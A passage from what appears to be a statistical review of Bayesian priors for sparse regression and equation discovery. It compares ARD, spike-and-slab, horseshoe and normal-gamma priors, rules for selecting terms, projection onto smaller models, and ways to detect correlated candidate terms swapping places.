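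The loss from maximising over a hyperparameter instead of averaging over it is smaller when all the terms share one hyperparameter, because they all help to estimate it. Rousseau and Szabo (2015), in *Asymptotic behaviour of the empirical Bayes posteriors*, prove in a general setting that the two methods lead to the same contraction rate. For the horseshoe, Piironen and Vehtari (2016), in *On the Hyperprior Choice for the Global Shrinkage Parameter*, warn that the τ found by maximising can collapse to zero when very few effects are real. Van der Pas and colleagues reply that keeping τ at or above 1/m prevents this. In their simulations with 400 terms, maximising gave almost the same errors as averaging over a prior with the same limits. Outside normal-noise models, the marginal likelihood usually has no closed form, which removes much of the speed advantage of maximising.

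**Sampling** averages over all the unknowns and is exact if it runs long enough. It takes more time, and the analyst has to check that the sampler has explored the whole posterior. Exploring it is hard with the horseshoe because the posterior is shaped like a funnel, so the sampler needs tiny steps where a coefficient's variance is tiny and big steps where it is large. Piironen and Vehtari found that standard software had trouble with the narrow end even in simple regressions. Giving the coefficients' individual scales lighter tails helped, but made the prior worse at shrinking small effects.

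**Variational approximation** replaces the posterior with the closest member of a simpler family of distributions, usually one that treats the unknowns as independent. This is an optimisation problem and typically much faster than sampling, but more computing time does not remove the approximation error. If two coefficients have a normal posterior with a correlation of 0.9, the independent approximation gets both means right but shrinks each standard deviation to 44% of its true size. Correlated terms, whose place in an explanation is most in doubt, therefore look more certain than they are. The approximation can also settle on one of several good combinations of terms and ignore the others. Piironen and Vehtari note that each new model often requires deriving the equations again.

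### Turning a guess about the number of terms into a prior

An analyst often has a rough idea of how many terms matter. If the guess is k₀ out of m candidates, the analyst can set w, the spike-and-slab prior probability that a term is active, to k₀/m, so five out of 100 gives 0.05. With w = ½, the expected number of active terms among those 100 is 50 and the probability that none is active is below 10⁻³⁰, so this choice is not neutral. A safer choice is to give w a distribution that favours small values.

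For the horseshoe, Piironen and Vehtari add up one minus the shrinkage factor over all the terms and call the total the effective number of non-zero coefficients. A term that the prior leaves alone counts as nearly 1, and one that it removes counts as nearly 0. If the inputs are uncorrelated and scaled to a variance of 1, the expected total equals k₀ when

τ₀ = k₀/(m − k₀) × σ/√n

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and n is the number of observations. For 5 terms out of 1,000 and 200 observations, τ₀ is about 0.00036σ. A common default gives τ a half-Cauchy distribution with a median of 1. With 1,000 candidates, 100 observations and σ = 1, a τ of 1 implies 909 effective terms, so half of the prior's weight lies on models with even more. Piironen and Vehtari suggest a half-normal or half-Cauchy distribution with scale τ₀ instead, which keeps the guess but allows the data to overrule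 it.

For the normal-gamma prior, solving the previous section's formula for the effective number of terms for λ gives λ = (k₀ − 1)/(m − k₀). Five terms out of 100 gives λ ≈ 0.04, close to the range in which the prior contracts well. The formula measures how the prior spreads variance among the terms and does not involve the noise, so "five" means something slightly different here than it does for the horseshoe. Standard ARD has no setting for a guess at the number of terms.

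The guess may matter more than the data. The table gives the inclusion probability under a spike-and-slab prior with c² = 9 for three guesses.

| Guess | Estimate of 2 | Estimate of 3 | Estimate of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 100 | 2% | 15% | 99.6% |
| 5 of 100 | 9% | 49% | 99.9% |
| 20 of 100 | 32% | 82% | over 99.9% |

The term with an estimate of 5 belongs in the model under any of these guesses, but whether to include the term with an estimate of 3 depends on which guess the analyst makes. The slab also matters, since increasing c² from 9 to 100 lowers the middle figure from 49% to 31%.

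The same check works for any of these priors. The analyst refits the model with a guess several times smaller and several times larger, and reports which terms change status. It also helps to draw the effective number of terms from the prior and compare its distribution with the posterior. If they look alike, the data have added little information about how many terms matter, and a statement such as "the model found five important factors" mostly repeats the guess.

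### Reasonable choices

Strong correlation between inputs is a problem for all four priors. Aguilar and Bürkner build the correlations into a shrinkage prior, which improved coefficient estimates in their simulations but gave only modest gains in prediction.

| Situation | Reasonable choice | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A quick first look at a moderate number of candidates | ARD from several starting points | Fast and gives exact zeros, but keeps many empty terms |
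| The reader wants a probability that each term belongs | Spike-and-slab with a Laplace or heavier slab, fitted by sampling | Gives inclusion probabilities directly |
| Many candidates, few real effects, some possibly very large | Horseshoe with τ scaled to the guess | Shrinks noise hard and leaves large effects almost alone |
| Classification, or data that barely determine some coefficients | Regularised horseshoe | Keeps weakly determined coefficients from growing without limit |
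| Little idea whether few or many terms matter | Normal-gamma with λ estimated by sampling | Can adapt from sparse to fairly dense models |
| Too many candidates for sampling | Variational fit, compared with sampling on a smaller version of the problem | Fast, and the comparison shows how far its intervals are too narrow |
| Strongly correlated inputs and a focus on the coefficients | A shrinkage prior that includes the correlations | Can recover the coefficients better |

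## Deciding which terms to keep

Korobilis and Shimizu (2021), in *Bayesian Approaches to Shrinkage and Sparse Estimation*, distinguish shrinkage from sparsity, in which most estimates are exactly zero. The normal-gamma prior gives no exact zeros, and ARD gives too few to leave a short list of terms, so the analyst usually still has to choose which terms to drop.

### How many empty terms ARD keeps

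ARD's cut-off of one standard error keeps 32% of the terms that have no real effect. In the running example, it keeps about 30 such terms beside the 5 real ones, so a reader interpreting the list would waste effort on six out of every seven terms.

Less noisy data do not shorten the list of terms kept, as Rudy and Sapsis prove for uncorrelated terms. Halving the noise halves the typical estimate for a term whose true coefficient is zero, but it also halves the cut-off for keeping a term.

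### Raising the cut-off

The simplest remedy that Rudy and Sapsis study is variance inflation. The analyst runs ARD as usual but multiplies the noise variance by a factor α, as if the data were less reliable than they are. For uncorrelated terms, this moves the cut-off from one standard error to √α standard errors, and the false-inclusion rate becomes

1 − erf(√(α/2))

where erf is the error function, which here gives the probability that a normal variable lies within √α standard deviations of its mean. The next table applies the formula to the running example. Its last two columns show how often ARD would miss a real effect of two or four standard errors.

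| α | Cut-off (standard errors) | False-inclusion rate | False inclusions among 95 empty terms | Missed, effect of 2 | Missed, effect of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 32% | 30 | 16% | 0.1% |
| 4 | 2 | 4.6% | 4.3 | 50% | 2% |
| 9 | 3 | 0.3% | 0.3 | 84% | 16% |

Setting α = 4 removes nearly all the false inclusions and almost always keeps effects of 4, but it also removes half of the effects of 2, because their estimates are as likely to fall below the cut-off as above it. The right α depends on which mistake would do more harm. An engineer looking for an equation of motion might accept missing a small term, but a doctor looking for side effects might not.

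Inflating the noise variance by a factor α also shrinks the kept terms further, because the ARD estimate changes from b − s²/b to b − αs²/b. With α = 4 and a standard error of 1, a least-squares estimate of 5 shrinks to 4.2 instead of 4.8. An analyst who wants to report effect sizes can refit the surviving terms with the real noise variance.

### Other remedies for ARD

Rudy and Sapsis also test a penalty on the prior variances. The simplest version gives each variance v an exponential prior proportional to e^(−hv/2), where h sets the strength of the penalty. The cut-off is then √(1 + hs²) standard errors. With h = 3 and s = 1 it is 2, as with α = 4. But if better instruments reduce s to 0.1, the cut-off drops to 1.01 and the false-inclusion rate returns to 31%, so the analyst has to strengthen the penalty as the data improve.

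Their other three methods run ARD, delete the terms that fail a test, and run it again on the rest until every term passes. They differ in the test:

- **Size.** Delete a term if its coefficient is smaller than a fixed number. As the noise vanishes, so do the false inclusions, but real effects below the cut-off are lost however good the data are. The outcome also depends on the units of measurement.
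- **Posterior density at zero.** Delete a term if the height of its posterior at zero exceeds a fixed number. As the noise falls, the posterior of a real effect narrows around a non-zero value and its height at zero collapses, so both kinds of error fade away.
- **A charge per term.** Subtract a fixed amount t from the log posterior for every non-zero coefficient. Treating each term separately, this deletes a term if its squared posterior mean, divided by twice its posterior variance, is less than t. For uncorrelated terms, the result is the same list as variance inflation with α = 2t + 1, so t = 1.5 corresponds to α = 4.

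If the candidates are uncorrelated and scaled to equal length, all five methods can achieve the same combinations of rates of false inclusions and missed effects, with suitable settings. The choice of method matters when the scales differ or the candidates are correlated.

### What the experiments found

Rudy and Sapsis compared the methods on 100 simulated datasets, each with 250 observations and 250 correlated candidate terms, 25 of which had real effects. They chose each method's setting with a corrected Akaike information criterion, a standard score that rewards fit and penalizes each term. The last column of the table gives the total number of terms kept, both real and false.

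| Method | False inclusions | Real terms missed | Terms in the final list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain ARD | 65.4 | 2.2 | 88 |
| Variance inflation | 35.1 | 1.8 | 58 |
| Penalty on variances | 60.4 | 2.0 | 83 |
| Size test | 3.4 | 3.2 | 25 |
| Density test | 5.7 | 2.9 | 28 |
| Charge per term | 12.8 | 2.7 | 35 |

The size test removed about 62 false inclusions but also dropped one more real term, leaving about as many terms as the true model has. Plain ARD's 65 false inclusions are not far from the 71 that the formula for uncorrelated terms predicts.

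The information criterion worked less well when Rudy and Sapsis tried to recover equations of motion. It kept unnecessary terms even when the true model was among the options, perhaps because the errors in numerical derivatives are neither normal nor independent. They therefore chose the settings whose results came closest to the known equations, which is impossible for a system whose equations are unknown. For the Lorenz system, a chaotic model with three equations and 56 candidate terms for each, the size test did best, possibly because none of the true coefficients is small. For the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, which describes chaotic waves, no method did well, even with settings chosen this way and only 0.1% noise. The penalty on variances most often missed all three real terms.

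Given these results, an analyst has no dependable automatic way to set ARD's cut-off in equation discovery. The analyst can instead refit over a range of cut-offs and report which terms stay, just as they can for a guess at the number of terms.

### One-coefficient rules for continuous priors

With the normal-gamma and horseshoe priors, the analyst has to derive the list of terms to keep from the posterior. A common rule keeps a term if its 95% credible interval, the range that holds 95% of its posterior probability, excludes zero. Carvalho and colleagues proposed another rule for the horseshoe, which keeps a term if its expected shrinkage factor, the fraction of the estimate that the prior removes, is below one half. Hahn and Carvalho's later review reverses this inequality by mistake. With a standard error of 1, the normal-gamma prior with λ = 0.1 and γ = 6.32 removes 61% of an estimate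 of 2 and 7% of an estimate of 5, so this second rule drops the first term and keeps the second.

The same rule would help little with ARD. Its shrinkage factor for a surviving term is s²/b², which falls below one half once the estimate is 1.4 standard errors from zero, so the rule would still keep 16% of the terms whose true coefficient is zero.

With a spike-and-slab prior, the corresponding rule is to keep the terms whose inclusion probability exceeds one half. Hahn and Carvalho (2014), in *Decoupling shrinkage and selection in Bayesian linear models*, cite a proof by Barbieri and Berger that this rule gives the single model that predicts best when the inputs are uncorrelated, but note that real data almost never meet that condition. All these rules are applied to one term at a time, so when several inputs carry the same information, each can look unnecessary.

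The analyst also has to choose coefficients for the shortened model. The analyst can copy them from the full model, but those values were estimated with the dropped terms present. Refitting to the data brings back the noise that the prior had removed.

### Selection as a separate decision

Hahn and Carvalho propose leaving selection out of the prior altogether. In their view, people want short models mainly because they "find fewer variables easier to think about", and that is a fact about readers, not about the system that produced the data. They therefore use the prior only to estimate the coefficients well and then look for a short summary of the result. The summary is the list of coefficients g that minimises

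(price per term) × (number of non-zero coefficients) + (average squared gap between the predictions of g and those of the full posterior mean)

For uncorrelated inputs with a standard deviation of 1, dropping a term whose posterior mean is m increases the average squared gap by m². The summary therefore includes the term if m² exceeds the penalty per term. Under the normal-gamma prior above, estimates of 2 and 5 have posterior means of 0.79 and 4.64, and dropping them adds 0.6 and 21.5 to the gap. With a penalty of 2, the summary omits the first term and includes the second at 4.64, with no further shrinkage.

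With correlated inputs, the exact solution requires a search through all combinations of terms, which becomes impractical at around 30 candidates. Hahn and Carvalho approximate it as follows:

1. Fit the full model with any prior and calculate its fitted values from the posterior means.
2. Run a lasso on these fitted values instead of the data, with a lighter penalty on terms whose posterior means are large. As the penalty rises, this produces a series of shorter and shorter models.
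3. For each model, use the posterior draws to calculate the share of variation it explains, counting its gap from the full model as extra noise.
4. Report the smallest model whose 90% interval for this share includes the full model's average share.

This method selected the same seven predictors under three different priors on US crime data with 47 observations and 15 predictors. Keeping terms with an inclusion probability above one half instead gave seven predictors under one prior and eleven under another, because four predictors had probabilities of 51% or 52%. The first method's list is easier to defend to a reader because it did not change with the prior.

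The procedure also separates how likely a predictor is to have an effect from how much variation it explains. In data on 442 diabetes patients, sex had an inclusion probability of 98%, but removing it from a five-predictor model lowered the variation explained only from 50.8% to 49.2%. A doctor looking for the main drivers of the disease could leave sex out, but should use the inclusion probability to judge whether it plays any role.

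Sometimes no short list of terms predicts well enough. For German credit records with 48 predictors, each predictor added a little accuracy and none dominated. Hahn and Carvalho suggest that about 35 might be enough. A sparsity-promoting prior could have forced a shorter list, but the reader would not have known how much accuracy was lost.

A short list of selected terms can be a sign of scarce data, because less data usually widens the 90% interval, and a wider interval lets smaller models pass. On protein activity data with 88 candidate predictors, the procedure kept seven with 96 samples. With 80 samples it kept six, and models with four or five were competitive.

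### Projection onto smaller models

Piironen, Paasiniemi and Vehtari (2018), in *Projective Inference in High-dimensional Problems*, develop a related method that carries the uncertainty of the full model, which they call the reference model, into a smaller one. For each draw from the reference model's posterior, they find the parameters of the smaller model that bring its predictions closest to the reference model's, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two distributions are. In linear regression, this amounts to an ordinary least-squares fit to the reference model's fitted values instead of the observed outcomes, which they call "fitting to the fit".

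The noise variance of the smaller model is

reference model's noise variance + average squared gap between the two models' predictions

In the running example, where inputs have standard deviation 1, 200 observations and a standard error of 1 imply a noise variance of 200. The combined contribution of the 95 empty terms to the normal-gamma predictions had a standard deviation of about 3.5, so dropping them adds about 12 to the noise variance and makes prediction intervals 3% wider. Unlike a truncated list of coefficients, the resulting five-term model allows for what the other 95 terms contributed.

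The full procedure has five steps:

1. Build a reference model that predicts well and check it against the data. For fewer than about a hundred inputs, Piironen and colleagues recommend all the inputs with a sparsity-promoting prior.
2. Rank the terms, either by adding at each step the one that brings the smaller model closest to the reference, or by running a lasso on the reference model's fitted values.
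3. Project the reference model onto the first term, the first two, and so on, without any penalty on the coefficients.
4. Estimate by cross-validation how well each of these models predicts data left out of the fit, compared with the reference model.
5. Choose the smallest model whose score is within one standard error of the reference model's.

Cross-validation has to repeat the ranking in step 2 each time it leaves data out. If the analyst ranks the terms once on all the data and then tests the resulting models on the same data, the short models look better than they are. The bias is larger when there are more candidate terms and less data.

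The reference model helps because it filters out noise before the selection starts. In a simulation with 30 observations and 500 candidates, of which 150 were relevant, Piironen and colleagues measured each candidate's correlation with the outcome and with a reference model's predictions. The correlations with the predictions separated relevant from irrelevant candidates much better. In another simulation, with 50 observations and 500 candidates, the projected models approached the reference model's accuracy as they included more candidates. Refitting the candidates selected by the lasso to the raw data led to overfitting and mostly underestimated the noise.

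Projection, the lasso, elastic net and ridge regression differed little in accuracy on several gene-expression datasets, but projection generally needed far fewer genes. The lasso selected fewer genes than projection only on the leukaemia dataset, where its predicted probabilities were worse.

The reference model does not have to be sparse, or even linear. It can be a Gaussian process or a neural network, and the projection then shows how much accuracy a linear model with few terms would lose. *Advances in projection predictive inference* (2023) lists later uses, including Gaussian processes and making tree models easier to explain.

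*Comparison of Bayesian predictive methods for model selection* (2015) describes an older stopping rule, which compares the short model's divergence from the reference with that of a model with no inputs. Piironen and colleagues prefer cross-validation because a divergence is hard to translate into lost accuracy. A short model can also differ from the reference and still predict as well, since the reference is never perfect.

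Projection finds the fewest terms that predict well, so it can drop terms that are related to the outcome. In one simulation, 25 of 50 candidate terms were relevant and carried similar information, and the one-standard-error rule kept only one. That term was enough to predict well, but 24 of the 49 dropped terms were also relevant. The explanation should therefore describe dropped terms as unnecessary for prediction, not as irrelevant.

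### From lengthscales to a list of inputs

In a Gaussian process, the analyst has to decide whether each input's inverse lengthscale, usually called its relevance, is large enough to keep the input. Cai describes five rules for making this decision.

| Rule | Procedure | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed cut-off | Keep inputs whose relevance exceeds a set value | The value is arbitrary and depends on the problem's scale |
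| Largest gap | Sort the relevances and cut at the widest gap | Fails when they decline smoothly |
| Inert reference | Add an artificial input known to be irrelevant, refit, and keep inputs clearly above it | Gives no guaranteed error rate |
| Inclusion probability | Use a spike-and-slab prior and keep inputs above one half | Needs a different and costlier model |
| Knockoffs | Build a synthetic copy of each input that mimics its correlations but has no link to the outcome, and compare the two | Methods for Gaussian processes are still in development |

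For ordinary ARD, the inert reference is the most defensible of the rules that need little computation, because it bases the cut-off on the data and model at hand. An analyst can also make a reference by shuffling the values of a real input. Knockoffs also limit the expected share of false inclusions among the selected inputs. With any of these rules, the inputs need a common scale before fitting, or a long lengthscale may reflect the units of measurement.

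Choosing a cut-off is harder with more candidate inputs. Cai tested three relevant inputs of different strengths among a growing number of irrelevant ones, with 150 observations. At 40 inputs, the two strongest were still clearly separate from the rest, but the weakest was almost indistinguishable from the irrelevant ones. No cut-off would have reliably kept it without also keeping irrelevant inputs.

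The lengthscales are also poorly determined. Even when observations fill a fixed region more and more densely, they determine only certain combinations of the lengthscale and the function's overall variance. Two fits can therefore make nearly the same predictions with visibly different lengthscales. Cai considers the ranking more stable than the values. Cai also notes that no general theorem shows that plain ARD with a cut-off finds the right inputs, although such results exist for Gaussian processes with an explicit selection step.

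### Fast variation and large contribution

Even a precise lengthscale would not measure an input's importance, because it reflects only how fast the function varies. If the function is linear in an input, its values at distant points remain closely related, so the fit gives that input a long lengthscale even if the line is steep. A small ripple needs a short lengthscale, although it may barely affect the outcome. Ranking inputs by inverse lengthscale therefore places those with linear effects too low.

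Paananen, Piironen and colleagues repeated Piironen and Vehtari's eight-curve test on 200 simulated datasets in *Variable selection for Gaussian processes via sensitivity analysis* (2017). They found that ARD gave half of the inputs a relevance close to zero. An analyst using a relevance cut-off could have deleted four inputs that mattered as much as the other four.

Two proposed replacements for ARD use the fitted model's predictions to rate inputs. One moves each training point slightly along a single input and measures how much the predictive distribution changes. The other measures how much the average prediction varies as the input moves over its plausible range, given the values of the others. With normally distributed inputs, both methods rated the eight inputs almost equally. With uniformly distributed inputs, both still gave higher ratings to inputs with wavier effects, though the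 differences were smaller than with ARD.

Cai recommends a similar score, the average squared slope of the prediction along each input, and writes that it distinguishes rapid variation from a large contribution. A simple calculation suggests why small movements do not fully solve the problem. The table compares three effects that an input with a variance of 1 could have.

| Effect of the input | Variance it contributes | Average squared slope |
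|---|---|---|
| Straight line with slope 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Wave, 1.41 × sin(3x) | 1 | 9 |
| Ripple, 0.14 × sin(3x) | 0.01 | 0.09 |

The slope score correctly ranks the ripple below the line, which an inverse lengthscale may not do. But the wave's slope score is nine times the line's, although they contribute equally. To show how much each input contributes, an analyst should report the variance it contributes or the accuracy lost when it is left out, and use lengthscales only for a first screening.

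## Checking whether the kept terms are the right ones

A short list of terms is misleading if it contains the wrong ones. To test a method for this, researchers simulate data from known equations, give the method a library of candidate terms that includes the true ones, and count how often it selects exactly the true terms.

### Tests with known equations

In *Fast and principled equation discovery from chaos to climate*, Zhang, Li and Carvalho (2026) tested their method, Bayesian-ARGOS, on seven chaotic systems of three equations each. For most systems, the library held 56 candidate terms, consisting of a constant and every product of the three variables up to fifth degree. They ran 100 trials from random starting points for each sample size and noise level. A trial succeeded only if every equation had all the right terms and no others. They called a method reliable if it succeeded in 80%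 of trials, or 70% for the Aizawa system, which has the most complicated equations.

Bayesian-ARGOS became reliable with fewer observations than SINDy on all seven systems. On five of them, it also needed fewer than ARGOS, an earlier method that combines a version of the lasso with 2,000 refits on resampled data. It tolerated more noise than SINDy on six systems and more than ARGOS on four. With noise of about 0.35% of each variable's standard deviation, it needed roughly 250 to 500 observations on three systems and about 5,000 on the two hardest.

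SINDy's success rate stayed below 30% on two systems at every noise level, but the comparison put SINDy at a disadvantage. Zhang and colleagues ran it with a fixed cut-off of 0.1, deleting any coefficient below it, and one true coefficient in the Aizawa system is exactly 0.1. An unbiased estimate of that coefficient would fall below the cut-off about half the time.

Bayesian-ARGOS gives each coefficient a normal prior with a fixed variance, scaled to the units of the data. This prior shrinks estimates much as ridge regression does, but it does not promote sparsity. The method instead removes terms in two other steps. Before the Bayesian analysis, an adaptive lasso cuts down the library of candidate terms, penalising terms less if they look important in a first fit. Afterwards, the method keeps only terms whose 90% credible interval excludes zero.

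Fung, Fasel and Juniper (2024), in *Rapid Bayesian identification of sparse nonlinear dynamics from scarce and noisy data*, compared ARD itself, run with Tipping and Faul's SparseBayes program, with SINDy and their own Bayesian-SINDy. Bayesian-SINDy gives the coefficients a fixed prior variance and removes terms one at a time as long as the marginal likelihood rises. They repeated each setting 10,000 times and also required the coefficients to be within 25% of their true values overall.

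- On the Van der Pol oscillator, ARD did worst of the three.
- On an oscillator with cubic terms, ARD coped with noise but needed more data than Bayesian-SINDy.
- On the Lorenz system, ARD withstood noise better than SINDy, but Bayesian-SINDy did better when data were scarce.

Fung and colleagues attribute ARD's weaker results largely to its assumption of constant noise. A measurement error in a variable has a larger effect on the variable's cube when the variable is large, so the noise in the regression changes over time. They also found that ARD often kept false terms with small coefficients, as expected from its lenient cut-off.

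Bayesian-SINDy and ARD were both fitted to 21 years of Canadian records of hare and lynx pelts, for which ecologists expect predator–prey equations with two terms each. Bayesian-SINDy returned exactly those terms. ARD added the cube of the lynx population, with a coefficient of 0.000036 and a standard deviation about 20,000 times smaller. An analyst who trusted that standard deviation would have called the extra term certain, but it is calculated with the terms already fixed, so it leaves out any uncertainty about which terms belong.

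### When more data make recovery worse

Bayesian-ARGOS succeeded less often on the Aizawa system once there were more than about 4,000 observations. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to collinearity, meaning that some candidate terms are almost exact combinations of others. They measured it with the variance inflation factor, the number by which correlation with other candidates multiplies the variance of a coefficient's estimate. Analysts usually worry when this factor exceeds 10, and for terms in the third Aizawa equation it was several orders of magnitude higher. It rose tenfold between about 2,500 and 100,000 observations.

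Collinearity probably explains only part of the problem. The variance of an estimate is proportional to the inflation factor divided by the number of observations. The factor rose tenfold while the number of observations rose fortyfold, so with independent errors the variance would have fallen to about a quarter. Systematic errors, such as those from smoothing the data and computing derivatives numerically, do not average out as observations are added. Collinearity magnifies them, and as the data grow, the credible intervals narrow around the wrong values until false terms pass the test.

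Two other failures fit this reading. On the Rössler and Sprott systems, Bayesian-ARGOS did worse with no noise than with a little. For Rössler, Zhang and colleagues found that the remaining errors had a pattern, which the method's noise model does not allow for. On the Dadras system, unusually influential observations in a sample of 100,000 caused the method to add a false constant term to one equation.

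*Trajectory-Based Bayesian Discovery of a Host-Pathogen Model from Quasi-Steady-State Observations* (Lagunero, Langer and Reisch, 2026) sets a harder test, in which the system has nearly settled before measurements begin. The true model has seven of the 20 candidate terms, and the data contain no noise. During measurement, the host population varies by only about 0.3% and the pathogen population by about 2%. ARD found the exact model in none of 6 settings, SINDy in none of 116, and three related methods in none of 238.

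Lagunero and colleagues used ARD only as a starting point. They recovered the model by searching nearby sets of terms, solving the equations for each set and comparing the marginal likelihoods. To check the result, they scored all 594,194 possible sets of six to ten terms. The true set ranked first, with a probability of 0.81, when they assumed a measurement error of 0.0000002. When they assumed an error of 0.00001, about 0.002% of the measured values, it ranked 2,287th among the sets of seven. Field biologists cannot count populations that precisely, so the method would probably pick a false model from real population counts.

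### Wrong equations that predict well

The closest alternative to the true model in Lagunero and colleagues' study had two of the seven correct terms and five incorrect ones. It matched the observations to within about 4 × 10⁻⁸ but was off by as much as 0.08 in the unobserved early phase.

Gallo, Anselmi and Lazzari (2026), in *The Dynamics of Discoverability*, show that an equation can score perfectly on held-out data and still be wrong. They used a three-variable model of the atmosphere and changed only the strength of its forcing, so that the same equations produced a steady state, regular cycles or chaos. When they removed every true term from SINDy's library, SINDy still explained all the variation in the held-out data on two of five trajectories that followed a small cycle.

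In the steady state, SINDy failed even when the library contained only the true terms, because these can combine into other equations that fit equally well. Recovery was nearly perfect with about 2,100 observations from either large cycles or chaos, so the system doesn't need to be chaotic as long as it visits states where the candidate equations differ.

One of their examples is a planet on a circular orbit. Its distance from the sun never changes, so a pull that weakens with the square of the distance and a spring-like pull that grows with distance can have the same strength at every observed moment. Data from an elliptical orbit, where the distance varies, would distinguish the two.

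Published recovery rates need careful reading because they may not measure whether an equation has the right terms. In *AutoSINDY*, Basiri and Nicholson (2026) report that their method had a recovery rate of 89.7% on six systems, against at most 45.0% for the alternatives. They count an equation as recovered when it explains more than 99% of the variation along a new trajectory, whichever terms it contains. A new trajectory is a better test than held-out points from the old one, because it may pass through new states. They also report that their method found more of the true terms than the alternatives did.

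A wrong equation can also be shorter than the right one. Feng, Mangan and Jayadharan (2026), in *Ill-Conditioning in Dictionary-Based Dynamic-Equation Learning*, simulated one prey species, x₁, and two predators, x₂ and x₃. The prey's true rate of change was

0.2x₁ − 0.118x₁² − 0.1x₁x₂ − 0.2x₁x₃

and SINDy returned

0.119x₁³ − 0.273x₁²x₃

The second equation has half as many terms, and none of them is right. It omits the prey's natural growth and the whole effect of one predator. Feng and colleagues found in two simulated systems that false terms tended to be strongly correlated with the true terms they replaced.

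### Why correlated terms can trade places

Suppose an outcome equals candidate A plus noise, each with variance 1. Candidate B has no effect of its own but has a correlation of 0.98 with A. On average, A alone explains 50% of the variation in the outcome, and B alone explains 48%, because B accounts for 0.98², or 96%, of the variation in A.

With 100 observations, A's estimate is typically ten standard errors from zero, so the effect itself is beyond doubt. Even so, B fits better than A in 16% of datasets. If A's true effect is z standard errors and the correlation is r, the chance that B fits better is

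Φ(−z × √((1 − r)/2))

where Φ(u) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below u.

| Correlation between A and B | B fits better, effect of 5 standard errors | B fits better, effect of 10 standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 6% | 0.08% |
| 0.9 | 13% | 1.3% |
| 0.98 | 31% | 16% |
| 0.995 | 40% | 31% |

The ARD marginal likelihood ranks the two one-term models in the same order as their fit, so choosing by marginal likelihood leads to the same errors as choosing by fit. A prior that treats A and B alike can't prevent these errors, because only the data can favour one term over the other. *Information theory and discriminative sampling for model discovery* (2025) points out that noise can also give an absent term a larger coefficient than a true one. A size cut-off between the two coefficients then deletes the true term and keeps the false one.

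Gallo and colleagues describe a check on the whole library that an analyst can run before fitting. It uses a matrix M, whose entries are the average products of each pair of candidates over the observed states. If the coefficients of two equations differ by a list of numbers δ, their predictions differ by an average squared amount of

δᵀMδ

In the example, M has ones on the diagonal and 0.98 elsewhere. Replacing A with B changes the coefficients by (1, −1), so the difference is 1 + 1 − 2 × 0.98 = 0.04. The number of observations needed to tell two equations apart grows in proportion to the noise variance divided by this difference. Here, 400 observations would reduce the chance of preferring B to about 2%.

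The smallest eigenvalue of M, 0.02 in the example, indicates how hard it is to separate the two most similar combinations of candidates. The analyst should put the candidates on a common scale first, since the eigenvalue depends on their units. If the eigenvalue is zero, some equations make identical predictions in every observed state, and more data from the same regime cannot separate them.

Data from other states of the system can help show whether the kept terms are the right ones. In the Lorenz system, the equation for the second variable contains both x₁ and x₂, which move almost together over short periods. With noisy data from 2.5 time units, Fung and colleagues' method kept dropping the x₂ term. With 10 time units, it usually recovered the full equations. Zhang and colleagues report that ARGOS often dropped the same term. In *BLADE*, Kong, Zheng and Lin (2025) chose new measurements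 where predictions were uncertain and existing data were sparse. Compared with random sampling, this cut the number of measurements needed by roughly 60% on a predator–prey system and 40% on a fluid equation.

Removing near-duplicates from the library before fitting, as Basiri and Nicholson do, makes the regression more stable. Feng and colleagues object that in biology each candidate term usually stands for a specific mechanism, so deleting one also rules out an explanation. They tested orthogonal polynomials, which are combinations of powers designed to be uncorrelated. Each set of polynomials helped only when the data followed the distribution that set was designed for, and the polynomials were sometimes worse than plain powers.

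*Data-Driven Equation Discovery for Nonlinear Liquid Film Flows* (2026) gives conditions under which a cut-off is guaranteed to find exactly the right terms. These conditions, like those of Castillo and colleagues for the spike-and-slab prior, require the effects to be large enough and the candidate terms to be distinct enough. An analyst can rarely check them because they depend on the true coefficients.

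### How to detect a swap

One test is to repeat the whole selection on a few hundred resampled datasets, each the same size as the original and drawn from it with replacement, and count how often each term is kept. For measurements over time, resampling whole trajectories is better because neighbouring points are not independent.

In a typical dataset from the example with 100 observations, about 84% of the rounds would select A and 16% would select B. In an unlucky dataset, most rounds would select B. The counts therefore indicate that the two are interchangeable but can't show which is right, so the explanation should be "A or B". Resampling also can't reveal an error that every round repeats, such as a bias in the derivatives.

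With a spike-and-slab prior, the analyst can read the same warning from the joint inclusion probabilities. Suppose that A alone has an estimate of 5 standard errors and B alone one of 4.9, again with a correlation of 0.98. If each has a prior inclusion probability of 5% and the slab variance is 9, the posterior probabilities are:

| | B in the model | B not in the model |
|---|---|---|
| A in the model | 3.4% | 58.9% |
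| A not in the model | 37.7% | 0.05% |

Software usually reports only the separate probabilities, 62% for A and 41% for B. A reader who treated these as independent would calculate a 22% chance that neither term belongs. In the table, that chance is only 0.05%, so one of the two almost certainly belongs, though probably not both.

Kashiwamura, Kato and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Sparse Identification of Dynamical Systems via Bayesian Model Averaging*, sample whole sets of terms for equation discovery and compute a separate inclusion probability for each term. An analyst can get the joint probability of two terms by counting how often they appear in the same sample.

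However, a sampler that adds or removes one term at a time can move from A to B only through a model with both or neither, and these are improbable. It may stay with A for the whole run and give A an inclusion probability near 100%. Kashiwamura and colleagues avoid this by running several linked samplers, some of them on a flattened version of the posterior where moving between A and B is easier.

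With the normal-gamma and horseshoe priors, the analyst can plot the posterior draws of two coefficients against each other instead of resampling. If the terms are interchangeable, one coefficient tends to be near zero whenever the other is large. ARD keeps a single set of terms, so the analyst has to resample.

### When there may be no short list

The tests so far assume that the true model has only a few terms. This is plausible for many physical laws but less so for economies, where hundreds of influences may each have a small effect.

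Suppose that 100 uncorrelated terms all have a true effect of exactly one standard error. A cut-off of two standard errors would keep about 16 of them, and their estimates would all be at least twice the true effect. A second dataset would also give about 16 terms, but only two or three would be on both lists. Each list would look like a sparse model, even though all 100 terms matter equally.

Giannone, Lenza and Primiceri (2021), in *Economic Predictions with Big Data: The Illusion of Sparsity*, asked whether economic data support short models. They used six well-known prediction problems:

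| Outcome | Candidate predictors | Observations |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly growth of US industrial production | 130 | 659 |
| Long-run economic growth of countries | 60 | 90 |
| Yearly US stock returns above a safe rate | 16 | 68 |
| Returns on individual US shares | 144 | about 1.4 million |
| Murder rates in US states | 285 | 576 |
| Court rulings on compulsory purchase of property | 138 | 312 |

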